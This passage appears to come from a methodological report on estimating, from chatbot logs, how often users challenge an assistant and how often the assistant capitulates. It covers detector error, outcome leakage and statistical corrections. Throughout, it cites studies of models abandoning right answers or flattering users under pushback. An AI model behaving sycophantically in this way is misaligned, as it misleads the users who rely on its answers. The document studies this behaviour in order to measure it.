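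None of the detector tests described so far compares these procedures on the same turns or reports one detector's accuracy on challenges in several languages. The closest is the spoken sarcasm test mentioned earlier, in which F1 with text, sound and video differed by only 1.4 percentage points between the English and Chinese datasets. But the datasets contained different clips, and one set may have been easier, so the similar scores don't show that the models are equally good at detecting sarcasm in both languages. A fair comparison would need matched conversations, such as the same exchanges written naturally by native speakers of each language.

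Until there is such evidence for the languages in a given log, labelling the original text directly seems the best default, since it discards the least information. Translation is still useful as a check. If a model labels a turn as a challenge in Chinese but not in English translation, a Chinese speaker should read it.

### Conversations from a Chinese chatbot

Logs from services outside the English-speaking world are harder to obtain, but *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes failures from a large Chinese chatbot. The researchers, from Tencent and Peking University, reviewed conversations from the live service to design a test of how well models follow long dialogues. They then took a separate sample of 1,875 conversations, each with at least four user turns, and used a language model to help identify the worst mistake in each. The model flagged a substantial problem in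 1,354 of them (72.2%).

This figure is not the chatbot's error rate, because an earlier filter selected conversations likely to contain a problem. It is also not a challenge rate, because the labels describe what the assistant did wrong, not whether the user objected. A researcher could use the sample to study silent dissatisfaction by labelling the user's next turn after each mistake, but Ye and colleagues do not report doing this.

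The study is more useful for explaining why Chinese logs are hard to label. Ye and colleagues note that colloquial phrasing made users' references less explicit, and that Chinese speakers omit the subject of a sentence more often than English speakers do. Without a subject, "不对，是五个" ("not right, it's five") could mean that the assistant's number is wrong, which would be a challenge, or that the user's own earlier number was.

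One part of their test measures whether models can work out what such a turn refers to. In each of 35 artificial dialogues, a short final question refers to something from much earlier, and a similar item mentioned more recently could be mistaken for it. A detector given only the latest exchange could not resolve these references. Of the 22 model configurations, Grok 4.5 did best with 78.0% of the available credit, GPT-5.5 received 69.0%, and the weakest received 20.8%. The dialogues are deliberately difficult, so a detector should do better on ordinary logs. Without an English version, we can't tell how much of the difficulty comes from Chinese.

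Ye and colleagues also provide some evidence that language models can label Chinese text consistently. Three models from different companies judged whether answers met fixed criteria, and pairs of them agreed on 94.1% of decisions. But challenges are less clearly defined than those criteria, and all three models can make the same mistake.

### Equal challenge rates that look unequal

Suppose a researcher runs one detector on 10,000 follow-ups in each of two languages, A and B, and 1,000 of the follow-ups in each language are challenges. The detector's recall is 0.7 in A and 0.4 in B, perhaps because speakers of B more often object indirectly. It wrongly flags 2% of the other follow-ups in both languages.

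| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| True challenges | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Challenges found | 700 | 400 |
| False alarms | 180 | 180 |
| Turns flagged | 880 | 580 |
| Measured challenge rate | 8.8% | 5.8% |
| True challenge rate | 10% | 10% |

The researcher would conclude that speakers of A challenge the chatbot about one and a half times as often as speakers of B, and might attribute this to B's culture being more deferential. A significance test wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the difference of 3 percentage points is about eight times its standard error. Collecting more conversations would only make the false result look more certain.

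A real difference can disappear in the same way. If 8% of follow-ups in A and 14.6% in B were challenges, the detector would flag about 7.4% in A and 7.5% in B.

Recalls of 0.7 and 0.4 are realistic. Liu and colleagues reported similar figures in two tests of their new prompt, though neither test compared languages. Newer models can also miss many of these turns. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, used GPT-6.1 Sol to find pushback in WildChat-4.8M. On a public set of conversations about recommendations, the model's recall for disagreement was about 0.45, with a precision of 0.86. It also missed 4 of 20 short turns in which users only repeated their request.

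Even with equal recall across languages, the comparison would not be fair. People may use a chatbot for different things in different languages. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) reports that searching for information was the main use of WildChat in Dutch, Portuguese and Russian. Factual answers contain more claims to dispute than poems do. The assistant may also make more mistakes in some languages, giving users more reason to object. Researchers should therefore compare similar tasks and, where they can, replies of similar quality.

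### How many turns to label in each language

To find out whether recall differs, researchers need people to label a random sample of follow-ups in each language. What counts is the number of true challenges in the sample, because other turns say nothing about recall. For recalls *r*₁ and *r*₂, the number of challenges needed per language is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*r*₁(1 − *r*₁) + *r*₂(1 − *r*₂)] ÷ (*r*₁ − *r*₂)²

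The 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For 0.7 and 0.4, *n* is 7.84 × 0.45 ÷ 0.09, or about 40 challenges. If 10% of follow-ups are challenges, annotators would have to read about 400 follow-ups in each language to find that many, and many more if the gap is smaller.

| Recall in the two languages | Challenges per language | Turns to label if 10% are challenges | Turns to label if 5% are challenges |
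|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.40 | 40 | 400 | 800 |
| 0.70 and 0.55 | 160 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| 0.70 and 0.60 | 350 | 3,500 | 7,000 |

A random sample of 400 turns may contain fewer than 40 challenges, so 500 is a safer minimum. Six gold sets of that size, 3,000 turns in all, would cover the languages in the first table, which account for 85% of WildChat's turns. For the remaining languages, it is better to report that the detector's accuracy is unknown than to assume it is the same as for English.

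Forty challenges are enough to show that a large gap exists but not to measure it well. A recall of 0.4 based on 40 challenges has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Even with no false alarms, a measured rate of 4% could mean a true rate from 7% to 16%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 370 challenges, or 3,700 turns, per language.

Annotators can also introduce differences between languages. If native speakers label language A while others work from translations of B, the second group will miss some indirect challenges, and the detector's measured recall in B will be too high. Each language needs at least two fluent annotators and its own kappa. Bilingual annotators could also label a shared set of turns in both languages, which would show whether the two teams distinguish questions from doubts in the same way.

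## How do detection errors bias counts of capitulation?

Unequal recall can make two languages look different when they aren't. Capitulation rates are open to more kinds of error because they depend on both which turns the detector flags and how someone judges the assistant's replies. Some errors raise the rate and others lower it, so missing many challenges doesn't necessarily make the rate too low.

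### Totals that look right

A detector can report nearly the right number of challenges even if many of the turns it flags aren't challenges. The number it flags correctly equals recall times the number of true challenges, and it also equals precision times the number of flagged turns. Therefore

flagged turns ÷ true challenges = recall ÷ precision

The number of flagged turns equals the true number of challenges whenever recall equals precision, however low both are. If both are 50%, half of the flagged turns aren't challenges, and the detector misses an equal number of real ones.

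The table applies the formula to published figures. The detectors looked for different things, so the table doesn't rank them.

| Detector and what it looked for | Precision | Recall | Flagged ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litman and colleagues' rules, corrections by telephone | 75% | 71% | 0.95 |
| Alloatti and colleagues' classifier, repairs | 79% | 66% | 0.84 |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues' prompt for Mixtral, any feedback | 43% | 57% | 1.33 |
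| Liu and colleagues' new prompt, any feedback | 61% | 36% | 0.59 |
| The same prompt, negative feedback only | 29.9% | 58.2% | 1.95 |
| Huang's prompt for GPT-6.1 Sol, disagreement | 86% | 45% | 0.52 |

The telephone rules come closest to the right total. They would flag about 636 turns, compared with 672 true corrections, but about 159 of the flagged turns would be false alarms, and the rules would miss about 195 true corrections. A researcher who checked only the total would overestimate the detector's accuracy.

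Biswas and Lin did not measure recall. Their totals are about right if it matches their precision of about 90%, but if it is only 45%, there are twice as many challenges and checks as they counted.

The ratio of flagged turns to actual challenges also changes with prevalence, because precision does. A detector with a recall of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.97 flags the right number of turns when about 7% are challenges, too many when fewer are, and too few when more are. If challenges make up 17% of the turns in one log and 5% in another of the same size, the first log has 3.4 times as many challenges, but this detector would flag only 2.2 times as many turns in it.

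### What false positives do to the rate

Suppose a log has 100,000 follow-up turns, 5% of which are challenges, and the assistant capitulates after 20% of those challenges. With the same recall and specificity as before, the detector finds 3,000 of the 5,000 challenges and wrongly flags 2,850 of the 95,000 other turns, so its precision is 51%. A grader, either a person or a language model, then judges whether the assistant capitulated after each flagged turn.

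Let *P* be precision, *g* the share of the correctly flagged challenges after which the assistant gave in, and *f* the share of false positives after which the grader says it gave in. Then

observed capitulation rate = *Pg* + (1 − *P*)*f*

If the detector is equally likely to find every challenge, *g* is the true rate of 20%. But *f* depends on the grader's instructions. Suppose most of the false positives are refinements, such as "Make it shorter", and the assistant does what the user asked. A grader asked whether the assistant changed its response to suit the user might score 40% of these replies as capitulation, while one asked whether the assistant abandoned a claim might score only 5%.

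| | Flagged turns | Capitulations if *f* is 40% | Capitulations if *f* is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True challenges | 3,000 | 600 | 600 |
| False positives | 2,850 | 1,140 | 143 |
| Total | 5,850 | 1,740 | 743 |
| Observed rate | | 29.7% | 12.7% |

The conversations are the same in both columns, but one researcher would report one and a half times the true capitulation rate, and the other about two-thirds of it. The error equals (1 − *P*)(*f* − *g*), so false positives leave the rate unchanged only if the grader happens to score 20% of them as capitulation.

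As in the comparison of two languages, a larger log doesn't reduce the bias. With 5,850 flagged turns, the usual 95% interval runs from 28.5% to 30.9% and already excludes the true rate.

High precision limits this problem. With a precision of 92%, the observed rate would lie between 18.4% and 26.4%, depending on how many of the false positives the grader scored as capitulation. But precision measured on one log may not hold on another. The 5% prevalence in this example is well below the 17% that *WildReward* reports for negative feedback in WildChat, and the table shows how much that difference matters if the detector, the grader and the assistant's behaviour stay the same.

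| True share of challenges | Precision | Observed rate if *f* is 40% | Observed rate if *f* is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 80% | 23.9% | 17.1% |
| 10% | 69% | 26.2% | 15.3% |
| 5% | 51% | 29.7% | 12.7% |
| 2% | 29% | 34.2% | 9.3% |

This can produce a false trend. If a company improves its assistant's accuracy, users will challenge a smaller share of its answers. The improved assistant would then appear to give in more often under the grader that scores 40% of false positives as capitulation, and less often under the other grader, although its response to real challenges hasn't changed.

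### Errors in judging the reply

The grader can also misjudge replies to real challenges. If the true capitulation rate is *g*, and the grader recognises a share *t* of capitulations and wrongly counts a share *w* of the other replies as capitulations, the observed rate among real challenges is *tg* + *w*(1 − *g*). With a true rate of 20%, a grader that recognises 90% of capitulations and wrongly counts 10% of the other replies would report 26%. It adds more false capitulations than it misses real ones because the assistant held its position four times as often as it gave in.

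Graders that rely on apologies can do much worse. In Lee's experiment, the small open model OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right" but abandoned only 19.7% of its right answers when it could reply at length. A grader that treated the concession as capitulation would report about four times the true rate. Qwen3-4B abandoned 13.6% of its right answers, and Lee found no replies in which it conceded verbally but kept a correct answer. The same grader would therefore exaggerate the difference between the two models.

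### Challenges the detector misses

Missed challenges don't bias the capitulation rate if the detector misses them at random. In the example above, recall of 0.60 affected the observed rate only through its effect on precision. But detectors tend to find blunt challenges more easily than hedged ones, and assistants may capitulate to the two kinds at different rates, which would bias the observed rate.

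Suppose half of the 5,000 challenges are blunt and half are hedged. The assistant capitulates after 30% of the blunt ones and 10% of the hedged ones. The detector makes no false alarms, but its recall is 0.9 for blunt challenges and 0.3 for hedged ones.

| | Blunt | Hedged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True challenges | 2,500 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| True capitulations | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Challenges found | 2,250 | 750 | 3,000 |
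| Capitulations found | 675 | 75 | 750 |
| True rate | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Observed rate | 30% | 10% | 25% |

The capitulation rate for each kind of challenge is right, but the overall rate is 25% instead of 20% because blunt challenges make up three quarters of the sample instead of half. The number of capitulations counted also falls from 1,000 to 750. Researchers who use these labels will therefore overstate the overall rate of capitulation and understate the number.

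In general, with perfect precision,

observed rate = true rate × (recall for challenges that led to capitulation ÷ overall recall)

Here the detector found 750 of the 1,000 challenges that led to capitulation, a recall of 0.75, while its recall across all challenges was 0.60. The true capitulation rate is 20%, so the observed rate is 20% × 0.75 ÷ 0.60, or 25%.

The assumed recall of 0.3 for hedged challenges is not extreme. In Wang and colleagues' test of implicit conflicts, 9 of the 16 models found at most 20% of the cases. Those conflicts weren't challenges, but the result shows that models can miss most of what users leave implicit.

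Reviewing the flagged turns more carefully wouldn't show how large this error is. In the example, the detector flagged 3,000 turns and missed 2,000 challenges. The true capitulation rate would be 15% if the assistant had held firm in all the missed challenges and 55% if it had given in every time.

### Outcome leakage

Recall can also depend directly on the assistant's next reply. Suppose the assistant says that Canberra is the capital and the user writes "Hmm, I always heard Sydney". This could be a challenge or a passing remark. If the detector's input includes the next reply, the detector will probably flag the user's turn when that reply begins "You're right, I apologise", but may not flag it when the assistant carries on with facts about Canberra. This is outcome leakage, where information about the outcome influences which cases enter the sample.

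Let *r*₁ be the detector's recall for challenges after which the assistant gave in and *r*₀ its recall for the rest. With perfect precision,

observed rate = *gr*₁ ÷ [*gr*₁ + (1 − *g*)*r*₀]

where *g* is now the true capitulation rate among all challenges. If *r*₁ is 0.90 and *r*₀ is 0.525, a true rate of 20% becomes an observed rate of 30%. The detector finds 900 of the 1,000 challenges that led to capitulation and 2,100 of the other 4,000, so its overall recall is still 0.60.

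Leakage also affects false positives. An assistant may reply to "Make it shorter" with "Sorry about that, here's a shorter version", and the apology makes the user's request look like a complaint. Suppose that 5% of the 95,000 turns that aren't challenges receive such a reply, and that the grader scores every such apology as capitulation. A detector that can't see the replies flags 3% of these 95,000 turns, whether or not an apology follows. A leaky detector, which can see them, flags 20% of the turns followed by an apology and about 2.1% of the others, which is also about 3% overall.

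| | No leakage | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| True challenges flagged | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Capitulations among them | 600 | 900 |
| False positives | 2,850 | 2,850 |
| Scored as capitulation among them | 143 | 950 |
| Observed rate | 12.7% | 31.6% |

The two detectors have the same precision, recall and specificity, so a standard test on a gold set would not distinguish them. But one observed rate is two and a half times the other, and neither is close to 20%.

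Detectors that label a whole conversation at once, such as those of Don-Yehiya and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, are exposed to this error, though neither group used its detector to calculate a capitulation rate. The prompts in Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) also give the grading model the full transcript. Huang's judge reads each user turn alone, so the outcome can't affect its label, but it also can't compare the turn with the answer the user may be disputing.

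### One model labelling both turns

Researchers often use the same model to classify both whether the user challenged the assistant and whether the assistant gave in, so one misreading can cause errors in both labels. If the model mislabels "Make it shorter" as an objection to the story, it may also label the shorter story as capitulation. A separate grader that classified the exchange correctly would label the assistant's response as following an instruction.

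A model can greatly overcount capitulation even if it rarely misreads ordinary turns as challenges or ordinary compliance as capitulation. Suppose it makes each mistake 3% of the time. Of the 95,000 turns that aren't challenges, it misreads 2,850 as challenges. If the two mistakes are independent, it scores 3% of those, or about 86, as capitulation. If the same misreading causes both, it scores all 2,850 as capitulation.

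| | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Capitulations after true challenges | 600 | 600 |
| Scored as capitulation after false positives | 86 | 2,850 |
| Observed rate | 11.7% | 59.0% |

Real labels would probably fall somewhere between the two columns. Measuring each label's accuracy separately wouldn't show where, because the columns have the same error rate for each label and differ in how often the errors occur in the same exchange.

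Anthropic Insights, Anthropic's tool for studying Claude's conversation logs, could produce such errors. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Claude reads each conversation and answers a fixed set of questions about it. Anthropic warns that if a question requires a judgement about every conversation, Claude will give one even when there is little evidence for it. For example, if a grader has to say how the assistant handled the user's pushback and has no option for "there was none", it will probably describe some behaviour anyway.

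Anthropic also warns that the descriptions tend to assume the worst, so mere agreement with the user may be described as "uncritical sycophancy". Its published accuracy figures for the tool cover conversation topics, not judgements of the model's behaviour. These warnings concern open-ended descriptions that the tool groups into clusters. Anthropic recommends classifiers with fixed categories for measuring how common something is. Fixed categories avoid vague clusters, but a model that answers two yes-or-no questions can still make the same mistake on both.

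A grader can also make the same mistakes as the assistant. If both models give Sydney as Australia's capital and a user correctly objects, the grader will record a capitulation when the assistant switches to Canberra. Huang raises a similar concern about using a GPT model to judge whether positions were correct when a related model simulated the users. That judge and one from another company agreed on correctness with a kappa of only 0.52.

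### How errors can reverse a ranking

Experimental results suggest that detection errors affect some assistants' capitulation rates more than others', because assistants give in to different kinds of challenge. The errors could therefore distort the ranking of assistants as well as the rates.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven models with about 760,000 replays of short exchanges. Each exchange contained a question, an answer (usually the model's own), a line from the user and a request to answer again. The study compared each replay with a control that left out the user's line, to subtract changes that would have happened anyway. Most replays used 240 short moral stories, and the model had to say whether the narrator's action was wrong or acceptable.

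Some of the user's lines asserted the opposite verdict, such as "I've thought about it and I'm fairly confident this was wrong," while others only disputed the answer, such as "I don't think your answer is right." Huang and Zhang ranked ten of the eleven models by how much each line moved them, leaving out GPT-6 Astra, which they had added after fixing their main tests. Rankings based on different opposing opinions had an average correlation of 0.82, and those based on different disputes averaged 0.88. But the average correlation between a ranking based on an opinion and one based on a dispute was −0.01, so a model's response to one kind of line was almost no help in predicting its response to the other.

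A detector that reads only the user's message would probably find disputes more easily than opposing opinions. "I don't think your answer is right" is a challenge whatever the assistant said, but a user who says an action was wrong could be agreeing with the assistant. Suppose users write equal numbers of both kinds, and the detector finds 90% of the disputes and 30% of the opposing opinions, with no false positives. The table uses two of the measured models.

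| Increase in changed verdicts, in percentage points | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| After an opposing opinion | 38.1 | 13.1 |
| After a dispute | 4.7 | 21.7 |
| Average over all challenges | 21.4 | 17.4 |
| Average over challenges the detector finds | 13.1 | 19.6 |

GPT-5 mini changes its verdict more often overall, but Haiku 4.5 appears to change its verdict more often in the detected sample. The detector's overall recall is 60% for both models, so comparing their overall recall wouldn't reveal the problem. Their ranking reverses whenever opposing opinions make up less than about 40% of the detected challenges.

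A detector that misses hesitant users can underestimate capitulation in one assistant and overestimate it in another. Haiku 4.5 moved by 35.6 points when the user leaned hesitantly towards the opposite verdict and by only 10.8 when the user was certain of it. Claude Sonnet 5 moved by 18.5 points for hesitant users and 31.2 for certain ones. With equal numbers of hesitant and certain opinions, the average is 23.2 for Haiku and 24.9 for Sonnet. A detector with a recall of 0.3 for hesitant opinions and 0.9 for certain ones would report 17.0 for Haiku and 28.0 for Sonnet.

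The moral stories have no agreed right answer, so these changes aren't all capitulations. Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where they could tell a correction from a mistake. When the user asserted the opposite answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51.1 percentage points more often than right ones, while Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. A grader that counted every change as capitulation would penalize Sonnet for its corrections. Haiku also changed up to 26% of its answers on the longer problems when the user didn't challenge them. Logs lack matched controls, so researchers can easily misattribute such changes to a challenge.

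It is uncertain how far the results apply to logs. Each replay contains one scripted line, and the rankings from opinions and disputes agreed better when models had to answer yes or no. The correlation rose to 0.65 in that case, but only to 0.34 when Huang and Zhang used the version of the question in which a bias towards "no" couldn't inflate the result. The recall values are also invented, but a reversal doesn't require unusual values, only that the detector finds one kind of challenge more easily and that the assistants respond differently to the two kinds.

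In Huang's comparison of real and simulated users, the choice of label changed the result. Real WildChat users pushed back after 20.5% of replies that contradicted a position they had stated and after 8.2% of replies that endorsed it. Users simulated by a GPT model pushed back after 27.1% of both, so they seemed indifferent to whether the assistant agreed with them. But after being contradicted, simulated users often wrote something like "I meant..." (21.2% of turns, against 5.7% for real users), which the labelling model classified as repair. A second model reviewed 40 of these simulated turns and judged that in 19 the user was insisting on the request in other words. Counting all repairs as pushback widens the gap between the two kinds of reply to 15.1 percentage points for real users and 17.8 for simulated ones, and the apparent difference in sensitivity disappears.

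### Anthropic's study of personal guidance

These errors could affect the results of Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which studied real conversations. Anthropic sampled one million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept only those from unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier then identified about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the conversations.

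People pushed back against Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% across the other subjects. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic suggests that Claude has more difficulty staying neutral under pushback because it is trained to be helpful and empathetic and is given only one side of the story.

The post also gives 9% as the sycophancy rate for all guidance conversations, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, so about 15.7% of all conversations should have contained pushback. Weighting the 18% and 9% rates by that share gives an overall rate of 10.4%. Rounding can't explain the whole difference, but the 15% may be a simple average across subjects of very different sizes.

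The 18% counts sycophancy anywhere in the conversation, including before the pushback, so it isn't strictly a capitulation rate. The classification also covered several kinds of behaviour, including excessive praise and whether Claude maintained its position when challenged. Claude can fail to maintain a position under challenge only in conversations with pushback, which could account for some of the difference between 18% and 9% even if Claude praised and flattered people equally in both groups.

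Anthropic says it manually checked a small subset of the grades, using conversations that users had shared as feedback, but the post gives no precision or recall for either label. Anthropic's 2025 appendix reports that people and Claude agreed on "pushback" in 89.8% of cases, but "pushback" there means Claude resisting the user, so the figure doesn't measure the accuracy of detecting users' pushback.

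If the pushback label had a precision of 0.6, and sycophancy was 9% in the conversations it wrongly flagged, the rate after true pushback would be

(18% − 0.4 × 9%) ÷ 0.6 = 24%

Missed pushback would also contaminate the comparison group. If recall were also 0.6, about 7% of the conversations classified as having no pushback would actually contain some. The corrected sycophancy rates would then be about 25% with pushback and 8% without. The true gap would be 17 percentage points instead of the published 9, because these random errors mix the two groups.

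Leakage would instead inflate the measured sycophancy rate. If the grader saw the whole conversation, as in Anthropic's 2025 study, it might recognise pushback more easily when Claude gave in to it. If it never flagged pushback wrongly but found 90% of the pushback in sycophantic conversations and 55% in the others, a true sycophancy rate of 12% after pushback would appear as 18%. Shared mistakes between the pushback and sycophancy labels could inflate the figure further.

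Detection errors could also explain the difference between subjects. People may object more emotionally to advice about a partner than to advice about a pension, which would make their pushback easier to detect. If people pushed back in 25% of conversations on every subject, a detector with no false positives and a recall of 0.84 for relationships and 0.60 elsewhere would produce the published rates of 21% for relationships and 15% elsewhere.

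## How can the counts be corrected?

Researchers can estimate most of these errors, and remove some, by having people read a random sample of the log. Which errors they can correct depends on how they draw the sample.

### Auditing flagged and unflagged turns

An audit sample is a gold set drawn from the same log that researchers ran the detector on. Checking only flagged turns measures precision but not recall, because every challenge the detector missed is among the unflagged turns.

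In the earlier log of 100,000 follow-ups with 5,000 challenges, a detector with a recall of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.97 would flag 5,850 turns. Of the 94,150 unflagged turns, 2,000 (2.1%) would be missed challenges, so annotators would have to read about 2,350 unflagged turns to find 50 missed challenges.

| Share of unflagged turns that are challenges | Turns to read, on average, to find 50 |
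|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10,000 |
| 1% | 5,000 |
| 2.1% | 2,350 |
| 5% | 1,000 |

A random sample can contain fewer missed challenges than expected. If 2.1% of the sampled turns are missed challenges, annotators would need to read about 2,930 turns for a 95% chance of finding at least 50. Even finding 50 would only give an estimate of the total number missed to within about 28% either way.

Flagged turns are much more likely to be challenges, so researchers usually read a larger share of them than of unflagged turns. They then have to weight each turn by the inverse of its chance of selection. The table shows a typical result if annotators read the assistant's replies along with 500 flagged and 2,500 unflagged turns.

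| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Turns in the log | 5,850 | 94,150 |
| Turns read | 500 | 2,500 |
| Turns that each one represents | 11.7 | 37.66 |
| Challenges found | 256 | 53 |
| Estimated challenges in the log | 2,995 | 1,996 |
| Capitulations found | 51 | 11 |
| Estimated capitulations in the log | 597 | 414 |

Estimated recall is 2,995 ÷ 4,991, or 60%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Without the weights, the estimate would be 256 ÷ 309, or 83%. The audit also gives a capitulation rate of 1,011 ÷ 4,991, or 20.3%, with a margin of about 5 points. The true rate in this example is 20%, and the machine labels alone gave 29.7% or 12.7%, depending on the grader.

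### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. A detector's observed share of challenges is recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). Solving for prevalence gives

true prevalence = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

In the example, (0.0585 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.60 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0285 ÷ 0.57 = 0.05, which is the correct 5%. But this result depends heavily on the specificity.

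| Specificity used in the formula | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 6.6% |
| 0.97 | 5.0% |
| 0.96 | 3.3% |
| 0.95 | 1.5% |
| 0.94 | −0.3% |

A gold set with 1,000 non-challenges measures specificity to within about one percentage point, so the corrected prevalence could be from 3.3% to 6.6%. Recall matters less here, since using 0.50 or 0.70 instead of 0.60 would give 6.1% or 4.3%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the corrected prevalence is negative, and so meaningless, whenever the observed share is below the false-positive rate.

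The correction changes the estimate less for common categories. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, applied it to an observed share of 26.1% and got 26.5%, because false alarms and misses nearly cancelled out. When the observed share is zero, however, the formula can only return zero or less. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports such a case, in which an automatic check on a chatbot that takes food and drink orders flagged none of 100 conversations, though a human reviewer confirmed 23 defects in them.

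*Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) divides the formula's uncertainty into three parts, which come from the samples used to measure recall, specificity and the observed share. If researchers measure recall and specificity on 1,000 randomly chosen turns from the example log, the corrected prevalence has a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, and about 69% of the variance comes from specificity. The observed share contributes about 1%, so running the detector on a larger log would hardly reduce the margin of error.

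Counting the challenges in those 1,000 turns and ignoring the detector would give a smaller margin, 1.4 points. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) worked out when the correction is more precise than human labels alone. They studied language models that grade other models' answers. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, none of the seven graders they tested was accurate enough to make the correction more precise, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

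Turns from one conversation tend to resemble each other, which also affects the margin of error. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to estimate how often comments from different peer reviewers were similar, and calculated its intervals by repeatedly resampling whole papers. Researchers with a chat log could resample whole conversations, or users if one person wrote many of them. The same study measured specificity on 94 pairs, and the model got 3 wrong. That result is consistent with a false-positive rate from about 1% to 9%, a range far too wide for a category as rare as challenges.

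### Error rates from another log

When researchers audit a log, the weighted counts already give the prevalence, so they don't need the formula. The formula is useful for applying known error rates to new turns, such as next month's conversations. This works only if recall and specificity stay the same, and both depend on what users write. Specificity falls when a log has more role-play or more requests like "Make it shorter", and recall falls when more users object indirectly.

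Suppose a second log also has a prevalence of 5%, but more role-play lowers the detector's specificity to 0.95. The detector flags 7.75% of turns. A researcher who corrects that figure with the first log's specificity of 0.97 gets 8.3%, which is further from the true 5% than the uncorrected figure.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports large differences of this kind when one model graded answers from two others. The paper measures *J*, which is recall + specificity − 1, the denominator in the formula. *J* is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose labels carry no information. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, *J* was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. On mathematics questions the values were closer, at 0.52 and 0.40.

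Dividing by a small *J* magnifies any mismatch in error rates. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same error rates for both models made the better model appear worse, with an interval that excluded the true value. He recommends reporting each model's *J* and the difference between the two *J* values, with intervals, before trusting a shared correction. For capitulation rates, this means auditing each assistant's conversations separately.

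### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct an average without estimating recall or specificity. They take the average of the machine labels over the whole log and subtract the average error in a human-labelled sample:

corrected average = machine average in the log − average of (machine label − human label) in the sample

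A capitulation rate is the share of turns that are capitulations after a challenge divided by the share that are challenges, so researchers can correct each share and then divide. Suppose annotators read 2,000 random follow-ups from the example log to correct the counts from the grader that reported a rate of 29.7%.

| | Challenges | Capitulations |
|---|---|---|
| Machine labels in the log | 5.85% | 1.74% |
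| Machine labels in the sample | 120 (6.00%) | 36 (1.80%) |
| Human labels in the sample | 104 (5.20%) | 22 (1.10%) |
| Machine's excess in the sample | 0.80 points | 0.70 points |
| Corrected share of the log | 5.05% | 1.04% |

The corrected rate is 1.04 ÷ 5.05, or 20.6%. A worse detector would have a larger error, but the error measured in the sample would also be larger, so subtracting it would still remove the bias on average.

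This reasoning requires a random sample from the same log, and researchers must not have tuned the detector on that sample. If they rewrite a prompt until it fits the labelled turns, the detector will make fewer errors on those turns than on the rest of the log. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that reusing data in this way makes the intervals too narrow. Researchers should therefore develop the prompt on one set of labelled turns and correct the counts with another.

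Removing bias doesn't guarantee a precise answer. With the error patterns in this example, the corrected rate has a margin of about 9 percentage points, compared with 8 for the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by adding a factor, λ, that controls how much weight the machine labels get:

corrected average = human average in the sample + λ × (machine average in the log − machine average in the sample)

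At λ = 0 the method ignores the machine labels, and at λ = 1 it is close to the original. The best value here is about 0.38, which reduces the margin to 7 points.

With 1,000 random labels, the formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) give corresponding margins for prevalence of 2.2 points for Rogan–Gladen, 1.4 for the original prediction-powered method and 1.1 for PPI++. PPI++ needs about 28% fewer human labels than a human-only estimate of the same precision. With a detector that has a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, it would need about 73% fewer. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for planning the number of labels. These reduce to the usual human-only formulas when the machine labels are uninformative.

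Rogan–Gladen can use human labels from a log with a different share of challenges, as long as the detector's recall and specificity are the same in both logs. If 17% of follow-ups in the labelled log are challenges, Rogan–Gladen still returns the correct 5% for this log. The original prediction-powered method returns 10.2%, because the detector undercounts challenges in the labelled log and overcounts them in this one. Lee and colleagues favour Rogan–Gladen for this reason, though Fiedler's results show that recall and specificity may not be stable either.

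### Design-based supervised learning

Prediction-powered inference in its basic form needs a sample in which every turn had the same chance of selection. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, allow unequal chances, as in the audit of flagged and unflagged turns. Their method, design-based supervised learning, has three steps:

1. A model learns from the human-labelled turns to predict the human label, using the detector's label and other information about the turn. Researchers split the data so that the model never makes predictions for turns it learned from.
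2. Each turn in the log gets a corrected label, which is the prediction + (*R* ÷ π) × (human label − prediction). Here *R* is 1 if annotators read the turn and 0 if they didn't, and π is the chance that they would read it.
3. The researchers use the corrected labels in place of human ones, for example to calculate a rate or to compare subjects.

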